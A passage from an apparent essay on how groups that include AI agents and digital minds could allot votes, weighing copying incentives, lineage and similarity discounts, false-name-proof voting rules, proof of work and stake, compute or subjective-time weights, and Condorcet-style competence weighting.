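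Control of the accounts was much more concentrated than the average suggests. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had told his own agent to register 1 million users. The site was by then advertising more than 1.6 million agents. If that total included Nagli's million, he alone could have won any vote in which each account had one ballot.

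When registration is free, the number of agents can far exceed the number of people with something at stake. If the agents are tools, a utilitarian would count their owners instead, which reduces 1.6 million ballots to about 17,000. These figures don't show that anyone copied agents to win votes, and little depended on the votes anyway.

### Welfare created in order to win

If copies do have welfare, the contest between the two sides might seem less wasteful, because some of the spending creates new lives. Suppose that, apart from the decision itself, each of B's 101 copies enjoys w units of welfare and sustaining it reduces everyone else's total welfare by k units. Total welfare is then 1,001 + 101 × (w − k) with the copies and B, and 1,000 without the copies and with A.

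A utilitarian who counts the welfare of new beings should therefore approve of the copying if w is greater than k. The election contributes only 1 unit to the comparison, so the case for creating the copies depends almost entirely on whether their lives are worth what they cost, as it would if there were no vote to win. A utilitarian who counts only those who would have existed anyway sees a loss of 100 units, plus the cost of the copies.

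Even someone who welcomes new minds would prefer 101 newcomers who favoured A, because the total would then be 1,101 + 101 × (w − k), which is 100 units more. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. A contest for votes gives people a reason to create minds whose preferences do conflict, because the new minds are meant to outvote the existing majority.

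Agents competing for votes also have an incentive to make copies that are cheap to run, whatever kind of life those copies have. Schwitzgebel points out that an AI person could save money by running its duplicates at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. A copy running at a hundredth of normal speed would experience a hundredth as much joy and suffering in a year, but would still get a full vote under one agent, one vote.

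A utilitarian should count the copies' welfare, but she need not reward their makers with votes. Once the copies exist, ignoring their stakes can lead to the wrong decision. But if the group announces beforehand that it will ignore them, nobody has a reason to make copies to gain votes. The utilitarian standard applies to the voting rule as a whole, so preventing wasteful copying counts in favour of the announcement. The drawback is that the group would also ignore the stakes of copies made for other reasons.

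### One vote per lineage

A *lineage* is an original agent and all the copies descended from it. A group could give each lineage one vote and divide it among the lineage's members. If an agent made one copy, each would have half a vote. If B's 900 supporters made 101 copies, they and their copies would still have 900 votes in total, and A would win.

Giving copies no extra votes removes the incentive completely, and it also gives the right result if the copies are tools. If they have stakes of their own, the result can be badly wrong. In the original example, choosing A would lose only 1 unit. But suppose B's supporters had made 10,000 copies over many years for reasons unrelated to voting. B would then be worth 10,900 units and A 1,000, yet A would win by 1,000 votes to 900.

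The loss is likely to grow as the copies lead separate lives. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI called Shriya who duplicates herself. One Shriya then works as a scientist while the other stays home with a baby. He suggests that half of the first Shriya's money should probably go to the second. If her vote were split the same way, which might seem natural on the day she duplicates, then twenty years later each Shriya would still have half the vote of a neighbour who never duplicated, even though the two may by then want different things from the government.

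The rule for dividing one vote among an agent's copies also matters. If the copies that exist on election day share the vote equally, a copy that deletes its siblings gains their shares. The copies' owner could also delete those that disagreed with him and keep the whole vote. If each duplication instead permanently splits the parent's share, deleting a copy destroys its share. But an agent that duplicates itself ten times, halving its vote each time, would be left with 1/1,024 of a vote.

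Some agents have no clear lineage. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum that runs from exact duplication to two AI parents blending their initial parameters to make an infant, which they raise slowly. In between, parents might choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and vary it a little. If the adolescent counted as a copy, thousands of families would share one lineage, but if it counted as new, the library would be a source of new votes. Counting lineages also fails for tools, since delegates that run the same commercial program belong to one lineage even if they act for ten different principals.

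### Waiting periods and limits on copying

A waiting period before new agents can vote would stop Robo-Elon from making a million voters in October. Schwitzgebel thinks eighteen years would be excessive for agents who are already mature adults. He considers seven years, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, but thinks this could still lead to political chaos after a few election cycles.

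Making copies wait before they can vote postpones the growth in votes without slowing it. If every AI person may duplicate only once a year, the population can double every year, and one agent can become 1,024 in a decade. With a seven-year wait, all 1,024 have the vote by year 17. The wait makes each vote more expensive, since someone has to keep the copy running, and it makes copying useless for winning a vote that is already scheduled. But a maker who trusts his copies to vote with him on everything can still gain votes by copying before he knows what the questions will be.

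For copies with welfare, the seven-year wait to vote also leaves their interests unrepresented during that time. That may be tolerable for a being that lives for eighty years, but a digital mind whose operator replaced it within seven years would never vote, and one running at ten times human speed would experience the wait as seventy years.

A limit on the number of copies would be more direct. Copies need computers to run on, so a shortage of hardware could slow growth in their number for a time, but it would be risky to rely on this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once robots can build factories and more robots, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months.

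The group would then need a legal limit, which is hard to enforce when anyone can make a copy on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor such computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. They also accept limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. These limits are consistent with the utilitarian standard, but they punish the copies for what their maker did. Taking away the maker's vote and giving it to a copy would be fairer to the copy, but it would hardly deter a maker whose copy wants exactly what he wants.

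Schwitzgebel also considers imposing humanlike costs and delays on AI reproduction so that AI persons fit into existing institutions, though he says this might seem needlessly restrictive to them. For a utilitarian who counts the welfare of new beings, a limit designed to protect elections might prevent far more welfare than any election could produce, if digital minds can live well on few resources.

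### Discounts for similarity

A group that can't trace lineages could look at how alike the voters are. It could score the similarity between two agents from 0 for strangers to 1 for exact copies. One formula gives each agent a weight of 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to everyone in the group, including itself. Ten exact copies then have a tenth of a vote each and one vote in total.

If the maker varies the copies so that each pair has a similarity of 0.5, each copy gets 1/5.5 of a vote and the ten together get about 1.8 votes. At a similarity of 0.1, they get about 5.3. The maker can lower the similarity by giving the copies different names, writing styles and hobbies without changing their political loyalties. Measuring similarity by past votes would not help much, because the copies could vote at random on nine questions that their maker doesn't care about and vote together on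 the tenth.

The group would also discount the votes of people who simply agree. Two strangers who want the same park for their own children would each lose part of their vote, although agreeing doesn't reduce what either of them has at stake.

### Proof of identity

Most online elections have a simpler problem, which is that one voter can register under several names. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, review the defences:

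- Asking for a social security number would identify people, but many would refuse to give one to a website.
- A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for humans and hard for computers, stops a program from registering thousands of names but does not stop a person from registering five by hand.
- Researchers have tried to design tests that a person can easily pass once but not twice, for example by making her confuse the second test with the first. None was reliable enough to use.
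- False accounts can link to one another freely but have trouble getting real people to link to them, so a map of who knows whom can limit how many names one person obtains.

A test for telling humans from computers is no use in an election open to artificial voters, because a working test would exclude all of them. Proof of identity can show that two names belong to two agents, but two copies of an agent are also two agents, and each could truthfully prove that it isn't the other. Identity checks therefore work well when every ballot must be traceable to a human principal, as with Moltbook's owners, but they don't stop someone from gaining votes by actually creating a million new voters.

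A group may not need to check every identity. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) works out when a group can remove the incentive to use more than one identity by checking only some of them and discarding some of those that fail. Majority voting is one of his examples.

The count can still be informative if some false names remain. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* models voters who each draw a number of identities at random from the same distribution. If the standard deviation of that number is as large as its average, and A has 1,000 real voters to B's 900, a normal approximation gives A the most ballots about 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is three times the average, this falls to about 78%. Random cheating adds noise to the count but favours neither side. This no longer holds if one side copies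 deliberately, because the two sides then draw from different distributions.

### Voting rules that resist false identities

Another approach is to accept that anyone can vote any number of times and look for a rule under which nobody gains from voting more than once. Economists call such a rule *false-name-proof*. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, as Conitzer and Yokoo note, because a voter who can cast enough ballots can always make her side win. Drawing one ballot at random and letting its owner decide fails too, because a voter who casts extra ballots is more likely to be drawn.

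For two alternatives, the best false-name-proof rule that treats both alike is the *unanimity rule*. If every ballot supports the same alternative, that alternative wins. Otherwise, the winner is chosen by a fair coin toss. Someone who favours A gains nothing from casting a second ballot. If everyone else also favours A, it wins anyway. If anyone else favours B, her first ballot is enough to ensure a coin toss, and more ballots can't improve A's chances.

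The rule discards nearly all the information that a vote is supposed to provide. With 100 voters for A and one for B, A has only a 50% chance of winning. If 1,899 of the 1,900 agents in the original example favoured A, one dissenter could reduce the group's total by 949 units on average. In an electorate of 100 whose members are equally likely to favour either side, disagreement is almost certain, so the rule does almost no better than ignoring the ballots.

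The problem is worse with three or more alternatives. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, characterises all the rules that treat alternatives alike and under which voters never gain by abstaining or by casting extra ballots. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Even if everyone agrees on which of ten alternatives is best, the most responsive of these rules chooses it only one time in five, because that is how often it is in the random pair.

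Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show why so little is possible. They require only that nobody gains by repeating their own ballot, and that nobody is worse off for having voted. Suppose Omar casts a second, identical ballot. By the first requirement, the result can't be better for him. By the second, it can't be worse, because a separate voter with his preferences would then have done better by not voting. Since Omar is never indifferent between two different results, the result must stay the same.

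Under a rule that resists duplicates, the outcome depends only on which opinions appear among the ballots, not on how many people hold them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that every such rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats voters equally. But 1,000 voters who agree count for no more than one, so the rule is useless for adding up stakes. They also prove that if the rule involves no chance, it must favour some alternatives over others. For instance, a group could adopt a project only if nobody objects, or adopt it whenever anybody wants it.

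Even so, a coin toss may be better than the copying contest. With 1,000 agents for A and 900 for B, the unanimity rule produces 950 units on average, because the coin favours each side half the time. Majority rule produces 1,000 if nobody copies, but only 100 after costs in the two-sided contest described earlier. So a utilitarian who expects such a contest should prefer the coin toss, though preventing the copying would be better still.

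### Making extra votes expensive

Charging for additional ballots makes much better rules possible. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each voter gains 1 if her side wins, casts her first ballot free and pays c for every further one. The cost might be the nuisance of opening another email account. The best rule still gives a unanimous choice certain victory, and otherwise gives the leading alternative a winning probability of

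1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra ballot costs c and raises a side's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an alternative that leads by three votes to two wins with probability 0.65, and one that leads by four votes is certain to win. An alternative with 1,000 votes against 900 is certain to win if c is at least 0.005. Close results become less likely as the electorate grows, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1.

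The result assumes that each voter pays for her own extra ballots. Suppose two voters favour A, two favour B and c is 0.15. If A's two supporters agree to cast one extra ballot each, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. To prevent such agreements, the rule has to respond more weakly as groups get larger. In the example with 1,000 voters against 900, Wagman and Conitzer's best coalition-proof rule gives A only about a 51.6% chance of winning at the same c. They also show that if c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of favouring A is between one third and two thirds, that rule disagrees with the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

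Human voters may struggle to organise and enforce an agreement of this kind. Copies of one agent are likely to find it easy, because they want the same things and can predict one another. A principal with a very large stake doesn't need partners, since another ballot costs very little compared with what the principal hopes to win.

Quadratic voting, where v votes cost v² dollars, has a similar weakness. Ten votes cost $100 if one identity buys them all, $10 if ten identities buy one vote each, and $1 if a hundred identities buy a tenth of a vote each.

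Charging for registration doesn't restore the quadratic price. Suppose each identity costs r dollars. A voter who wants v votes and spreads them over m identities pays

v²/m + rm.

The total cost is smallest when m = v/√r, where it equals 2v√r. Each vote then costs 2√r, however many are bought. If an identity costs one cent, anyone can buy as many votes as she likes at 20 cents each. Quadratic voting was meant to avoid this kind of flat price.

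Splitting also defeats the standard pricing scheme, under which people report their stakes and pay for the loss they impose on others. Suppose Ruth would gain 1 from a renovation, while Ines and Tom would each lose 1. If Ruth reports a gain of 3 under each of two names, the renovation passes and total welfare falls by 1. Neither name pays, because the renovation would still have passed by 3 to 2 without that name's report.

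Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, prove that the problem is general. For nearly all sets of possible preferences, no scheme with payments can always choose the outcome with the highest total utility, leave nobody with a reason to use false names, and ensure that nobody loses by taking part. They find schemes that achieve the first two if participation is compulsory. Their example is a community of software developers who must live with the community's decisions and could create dummy accounts to influence them. Duty or reputation may keep known developers in such a scheme even when taking part makes them worse off. An anonymous agent would be much harder to hold to the same obligation, since it could abandon its account and register again.

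## Agents tied to hardware

An agent loses nothing by abandoning an account, but it cannot run without a computer, so hardware may limit the number of voters in a way that account names can't. Some agents each need their own machine, as a robot needs its body. Others share a machine and compete for its running time.

### One body, one vote

Suppose every voter must have a robot body, and a body costs $20,000. To overturn a majority of 1,000 to 900, the smaller side needs 101 more bodies, which cost about $2 million. If software copies could vote without bodies and cost 10 cents each, the same result would cost about $10. The price of bodies would therefore protect a vote about a swimming pool, but not one about a billion-dollar contract.

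If each robot has one vote, the cost of an extra vote is the cost of having another robot on election day. A backer who can resell a $20,000 robot for $19,000 pays only $1,000 for its vote, and a company whose robots already work in its warehouses gets their votes for almost nothing.

If each machine houses one mind with its own welfare, one vote per agent is the same as one vote per machine, and this rule matches votes to stakes about as well as equal voting does among people. Votes in proportion to computation would match stakes less well, because a robot might use most of its processor for vision. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex handles detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

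A mind can control a body without being inside it. In the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes simulated people who receive signals from a robot's cameras and send signals back to move its hands. One such person might operate several robots, or ten might take turns operating one, so counting bodies would give the wrong number of people in either case.

### Ten agents or one fast one

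Suppose one computer runs ten agents at normal speed, and an identical computer runs a single agent, Nova, ten times as fast. The eleven agents vote on which computer gets a more pleasant virtual environment for the next calendar year. The improvement adds 1 unit of welfare to each year an agent experiences.

| Basis for votes | Ten agents | Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 1 |
| Machines | 1 | 1 |
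| Computation | 10 | 10 |
| Subjective time | 10 | 10 |

*Subjective time* is time as an agent experiences it. Nova experiences ten years in one calendar year, so if welfare grows with subjective time, both sides have 10 units of welfare at stake and the vote should tie. One vote per machine gives the same result only because both computers are fully used. If the first computer ran only two agents at normal speed and left its remaining capacity idle, this rule would still produce a tie, though the stakes would be 2 units and 10 units.

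Allotting votes in proportion to computation removes the gain from copying. An owner who replaces ten agents running at normal speed with 1,000 that each run at a hundredth of that speed still has ten votes. Unlike one vote per lineage, this rule also gives a larger population more weight if it uses more computers.

But the computation an agent uses can change without changing its subjective time. If an engineer finds a way to produce the ten agents' thoughts with half the computation, they lose half their votes even though their lives stay the same. An agent could also gain votes by doing unnecessary calculations. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) bases one estimate on the production and efficiency of AI chips and another on how widely people will adopt digital minds for various uses. The supply of chips limits how many minds can run, but the number also depends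 on what people use the chips for.

Minds may also differ in size. Shulman and Bostrom consider that welfare might grow more slowly or faster than the cost of building a mind. Suppose one large mind uses as much computation as 100 small ones, each with a stake of 1. The large mind has a stake of 10 if welfare grows with the square root of computation, and 1,000 if it grows with the 1.5th power. In both cases, votes based on computation would give the large mind 100 votes and the small minds 100 in total, which is right only if welfare is proportional to computation.

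### Whether a faster mind has more at stake

Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than ours, given enough hardware. They hold that the benefit to such a mind of living longer should be measured in subjective time. They add that a speed-up benefits minds that already exist, so even a utilitarian who ignores the welfare of new beings should count it.

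At modest speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, so computation is a fair measure of subjective time. Near the limits of the technology, the hardware needed grows faster than the speed. If running a mind a thousand times as fast took 3,000 times the hardware, votes based on computation would give it three times the weight that its subjective time justifies.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen uses a thought experiment to present the strongest case for subjective time, a case he then rejects. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later simulate her life on a computer, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Both simulations perform the same computation and, by assumption, produce the same experiences. It seems natural to think that both simulated Simones benefit equally, in which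 case clock time cannot be what matters.

Mogensen replies that the two lives are indistinguishable only if we match their moments by their place in Simone's story instead of by the clock, and that matching them this way assumes the point in dispute. He adds that two experiences aren't shown to be equally good or bad just because every moment of one has a matching moment in the other. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. Every moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one, but two seconds of pain still seem worse than one.

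Mogensen also asks what it means for an experience to feel longer. One theory is that time seems to slow down, as people report after car crashes, when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. He sees no reason why faster thoughts should in themselves make a pain worse. Another theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that a longer-feeling experience has more of them. This could matter if we were unconscious between frames, because more frames would fill more of the clock time with pain. But the effect would have a limit. If frames lasted 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them 10, closing every gap would make the pain only 25% worse, far short of Nova's tenfold difference.

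The two-second pain example seems less convincing for digital agents. A computer that produces two seconds of pain instead of one may perform twice as many steps, so that subjective time also doubles. Or it may perform the same steps at half the speed, and then it is far from obvious that the longer pain is worse. Mogensen's view also implies that an operator could make a simulated day of agony almost harmless by running it in a thousandth of a second, even though the victim would remember a whole day. Subjective time therefore looks like the better measure for these agents, but real doubt remains because there is no agreed account of it.

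That doubt affects Nova's weight. Let p be the probability that stakes grow with subjective time, and suppose that both views assign the same stake to an agent at normal speed. Her expected stake is then

10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

If p is 0.5, Nova's weight should be 5.5, and the ten agents should win, as they should at any p below 1. If Nova ran twenty times as fast as normal, she should win when p is above about 0.47.

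Running faster does not always give an agent more at stake in a decision. If Nova will live for 80 subjective years at any speed, running ten times as fast compresses her life into eight calendar years. A permanent change to her environment would affect the same 80 years of experience as it would for a slower agent with the same subjective lifespan. She has more at stake only when the decision covers a fixed calendar period.

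### How much experience a machine holds

Counting machines is harder still if the amount of experience depends on how engineers build them. Suppose a robot carries three identical processors in case one fails. Like the paired components described earlier, they support only one mind if they combine their results after every elementary operation. But suppose they work separately for several minutes before comparing results. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that an insulated part of a circuit produces its own experience if it would have produced one without the rest of the circuit. If Duplication is true, the robot would then have three identical experiences at once. With smaller insulated parts, only fragments of the experience would occur more than once.

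The robot behaves the same with either design. One vote per machine gives it too little weight if it has three experiences, and votes based on computation give it too much if it has one.

Bostrom also considers a computer with unreliable parts. It runs a program that would produce a conscious mind on an ordinary computer, but its components give the correct output only with a certain probability. By luck, every output is correct. There would be an experience if the components were almost perfectly reliable, but not if their outputs were pure chance, since the computer would only have imitated the program by accident. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience suddenly appears at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity rises gradually, so a machine might contain 0.85 of a mind.

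A pain in such a mind would feel exactly like a pain in a whole one, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. The agent's stake would be 0.85, but it could not discover this by examining its own feelings. Bostrom also mentions an interpretation on which it is indeterminate whether the machine runs the program at all. The problem hardly affects today's computers, whose parts he considers reliable enough to run programs in the full sense.

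A more practical problem is that the clusters of chips that run language models often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what follows if one of these computations would be conscious in isolation. He describes one position on which a cluster could hold many minds and another on which it could hold at most one, and he sees no clear way to choose between them. So ten agents that share a cluster might have ten stakes between them or only one.

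Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, adds that engineers may be able to raise or lower the plausibility that a system is conscious without changing its algorithm. If voting weight depended on the estimated amount of experience, an owner could try to gain weight by rewiring a machine, and the group would have to inspect its circuits to detect the change.

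### Bitcoin's proof of work

The cryptocurrency Bitcoin bases voting power on computation. It has no list of members, and anyone can join under any number of names. Users still have to agree on the order of payments, because otherwise someone could spend the same coin twice. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the paper that proposed the system, uses a method known as *proof of work*:

1. Computers collect new payments into a block. Each block contains a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the block before it.
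2. Each computer adds a number to its block and calculates the new block's hash. It tries different numbers until the hash begins with enough zeros.
3. The first computer to succeed sends its block to the others. They can check the hash with a single calculation, and they accept the block by starting work on the next one.
4. If two chains of blocks compete, computers follow the one that took the most work.

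Each additional zero required at the start of the hash, written in binary, doubles the number of guesses needed on average, so twenty zeros take about a million. There is no shortcut, so a participant who makes a tenth of all the guesses finds about a tenth of the blocks, whether she uses one name or a thousand. Nakamoto rejects one vote per internet address because someone could obtain many addresses, and describes proof of work as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". In practice, voting weight is proportional to computation, so a processor that guesses twice as fast has twice the influence.

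The system limits what a minority can do. To reverse a payment, an attacker must build an alternative chain that overtakes the existing one. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and is z blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is

(q / (1 − q))ᶻ

when q is below one half. By Nakamoto's calculation, a seller who wants to keep the risk below 0.1% should wait for 5 further blocks if a potential attacker has 10% of the power, and for 340 if he has 45%. With more than half, the attacker always catches up. But even then he can only take back his own recent payments. The other computers would reject a block in which he created coins from nothing or spent someone else's.

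Nakamoto also gives miners, the people who run these computers, a reason to be honest. Whoever finds a block earns new coins and transaction fees, so someone with most of the computing power should earn more by following the rules than by damaging the currency. This argument is convincing for a miner whose wealth is in bitcoin, but weaker for someone who rents the machines for a week and has bet that the price will fall.

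Proof of work involves the same kind of waste as a copying contest. The puzzles automatically become harder when blocks arrive too fast, so if every miner doubled her machines, nobody's share of the rewards would change. As with the two rich backers, competition pushes total spending towards the value of the prize.

### Voting with deposited coins

Some cryptocurrencies use *proof of stake* instead. Participants deposit coins and gain influence in proportion to the deposit, and they may lose part of the deposit if they break the rules. Here "stake" means the deposit, not the welfare that depends on a decision. Splitting 100 coins among 100 names gains no extra influence, and nobody has to use electricity on guesses.

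Owning coins is better evidence than owning machines that a voter cares about the currency's future, because the machines may have other uses. But the number of coins does not measure how much the voter cares. Suppose Tom's life savings are 10 coins, while Vera has 1,000 coins that make up a tenth of her wealth. If the price halves, Tom loses half of his wealth and Vera loses 5% of hers. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, Tom has about 13 times as much at stake as Vera, who has 100 times as many votes. People who own no coins have no votes, even if their jobs depend on a company that uses the currency.

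Unequal voting power does much less harm when voters only need to agree on one reliable record of payments than it would if the same votes decided how to tax people or whether to keep an agent running.

### When ownership is evidence of a stake

Votes based on the ownership of machines match people's stakes only if several conditions hold:

- People own machines roughly in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose from the decisions.
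- Buying a machine is about as great a sacrifice for one voter as for another.
- Nobody can acquire machines just for the vote and then get rid of them.
- Few people without machines have much at stake.

The homeowners might meet these conditions if each contributed computers to a shared cluster in proportion to her planned use. Allocating votes by computer would then be reasonable for setting the cluster's schedule, but not for deciding whether to renovate the pool.

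If the machines house agents with welfare, the votes must reflect those agents' interests rather than the owner's. Each unit of computation must also support about the same amount of welfare. Otherwise an owner could fill a room with computers that feel nothing and outvote a smaller machine that houses ten conscious agents.

### Agents that cannot leave their machine

Even if these conditions hold for most decisions, they can fail badly in a decision about the machine itself. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which digital people exist only as long as a server's owner runs them. They have full legal rights, and each begins with a prepaid contract to be run until at least 100 years after the birth of the person they copy. When the contract runs out, the owner may stop running them.

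Suppose five homeowners would each gain 1 unit of welfare by scrapping an old server, but an agent running on it would lose 40 units of future welfare. With equal votes, they would scrap it by five to one, and total welfare would fall by 35. The agent's vote should have a weight of 40, to match its stake, if it can't move or be restored from a copy. If it could move to another server and lose only 2 units by doing so, its stake would be 2. If its only protection were a saved copy with a 90% chance of being restored, and restoration counted as survival, its stake would be 4, since it would have a 10% chance of losing 40 units. In either case, scrapping the server would be right, because the homeowners would gain 5 units in total.

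Officials could more easily check whether an agent can move to other hardware than measure its feelings. But extra weight for agents that can't move would give Vera a reason to delete an agent's saved copy to keep the server. A prepaid contract would protect the agent without giving it a permanently larger vote, and would also make each new agent much more expensive to create.

Agents that share a machine can also threaten one another. Suppose six of ten agents vote to switch off the other four and divide their running time. Each of the six would then run two thirds faster. If welfare is proportional to subjective time, the six together gain as much as the other four lose, so the total stays the same. If welfare depends on clock time, the six gain nothing and the four still lose everything. With one vote per agent, the proposal passes six to four in either case.

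## Voting among agents that share one goal

The six agents had a reason to switch off the other four only because each wanted more running time for itself. Agents that all want the same outcome have no such conflict. Suppose the homeowners assign several agents to fix the pool's cracked concrete, and each agent's only goal is the cheapest safe repair. They can patch the concrete (A) or replace it (B), and they disagree only about how long the old concrete will last.

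Agents have a *shared goal* when they all rank every outcome and every gamble in the same way. They then have the same utility function, so any positive weights in Harsanyi's sum produce the same ranking. Comparing their stakes therefore gives no reason to prefer equal votes to unequal ones, and the only use of a vote is to pool what the agents know.

A utilitarian values the agents' knowledge for what they do with it. If achieving their shared goal raises total welfare, and wrongly choosing either of the two alternatives does equal harm, the best voting rule is the one most likely to pick the better alternative. If their goal were instead to increase repair costs, better information would make them more harmful.

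### Condorcet's jury theorem

A voter's *competence* is the probability that she picks the alternative that is in fact better. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups of competent voters. It makes these assumptions:

- One of two alternatives is better, and before the vote each is equally likely to be the better one.
- Every voter has the same competence, p, which is above one half.
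- Voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
- Everyone votes for the alternative that their own evidence favours, and the majority decides.

It follows that as a group with an odd number of voters grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, with a probability approaching 1.

Suppose three voters each have a competence of 0.7 and judge independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The probability that the first voter is wrong and the other two outvote her is 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147, and the probability that she is right and they outvote her is 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063. The difference, 0.084, is the gain in accuracy from having three voters instead of one.

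| Voters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.784 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.922 |
| 101 | 0.98 | over 0.9999 |

If competence is below one half, larger groups do worse. Three voters with a competence of 0.4 reach the right answer with probability 0.352.

### Weights that match competence

Now suppose that competence varies, and write pᵢ for voter i's. A ballot for A from voter i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if A is better than if B is. A ballot for B from the same voter favours B by the same factor. Because A and B start out equally likely and the voters err independently, Bayes' rule lets us multiply these factors. The odds that A is better are

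(product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters).

The group should choose A when this ratio is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A should win when

sum of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over A's supporters > sum of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over B's supporters.

The most accurate rule is a weighted majority rule in which each voter's weight is the logarithm of her odds of being right. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives this rule for people who have identical objectives but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm.

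| Competence | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets negative weight because her vote is evidence for the other side.

Suppose a specialist agent has a competence of 0.9 and two generalists have 0.6 each. With equal votes, the group is right with probability 0.792. This is the sum of the probability that the specialist and at least one generalist are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756) and the probability that the specialist is wrong but both generalists are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). With the best weights, the specialist gets 2.20 and the two generalists get 0.81 combined, so the specialist decides alone and the group is right with probability 0.9. Six generalists would all have to disagree with the specialist, on independent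 evidence, to justify overruling it.

Weaker voters can still be useful when the best ones disagree. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with five voters, two who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6. Simple majority is right with probability 0.877, less than either strong voter alone. The best weights raise this to 0.927 by letting the two strong voters decide when they agree and a majority of the other three decide when they don't.

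Equal votes can also be best when voters differ slightly in competence. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three voters have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the third should decide alone. If the first voter's competence rises to 0.65, simple majority becomes best, because any two voters then outweigh the third. In general, simple majority is as accurate as the best weights if even the least competent majority has at least as much combined weight as everyone else. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions under which the two rules coincide.

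These weights avoid the problem of exaggeration that arises when votes are weighted by stakes. An agent that only wants the right repair may overestimate its competence, but it has no reason to exaggerate it deliberately, since misleading the group would make a bad repair more likely.

### Not knowing who is competent

Suppose the homeowners know that one of the three agents is the specialist but can't tell which. Equal votes still give the right answer with probability 0.792, whereas letting a randomly chosen agent decide gives it with probability only 0.7. If the homeowners try to identify the specialist and succeed with probability t, the agent they choose is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3t, which beats equal votes only if t is above 0.64. As with stakes, not knowing how individuals differ supports equal votes, but here there is no dispute about how to compare the voters' welfare.

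*The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) is less favourable to simple majority. Sapir assumes that the best weights follow an exponential distribution, so that most voters are only slightly competent and a few are very good. In groups of three, letting the most competent voter decide is the best rule 75% of the time, and simple majority is best 25% of the time. In groups of five, the figures are 31% and 1%, and some intermediate set of weights is best in the remaining cases. But a group can follow the best voter only if it knows who she is. The percentages also don't show how much accuracy a group loses by using simple majority when another rule is best. The loss could be very small in many of those groups.

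Among people, even reliable knowledge of who is more competent might not justify giving them unequal votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), David Estlund grants that some people are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A generalist agent whose only goal is the right repair would have no such objection, and should want the specialist to decide even if its own vote then counts for nothing.

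### Copies that make the same mistakes

Now suppose someone makes ten copies of a generalist. The copies run the same program and read the same survey of the concrete, so they always vote the same way. With one vote each, they outvote the specialist ten to one, and the group's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

Competence weights don't solve this if the group treats the copies as independent, because ten weights of 0.41 add up to 4.1, more than the specialist's 2.2. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs whose errors are independent of one another and giving each bloc the weight that fits its competence as a whole. The ten copies then share a single weight of 0.41, so the specialist's vote decides the outcome.

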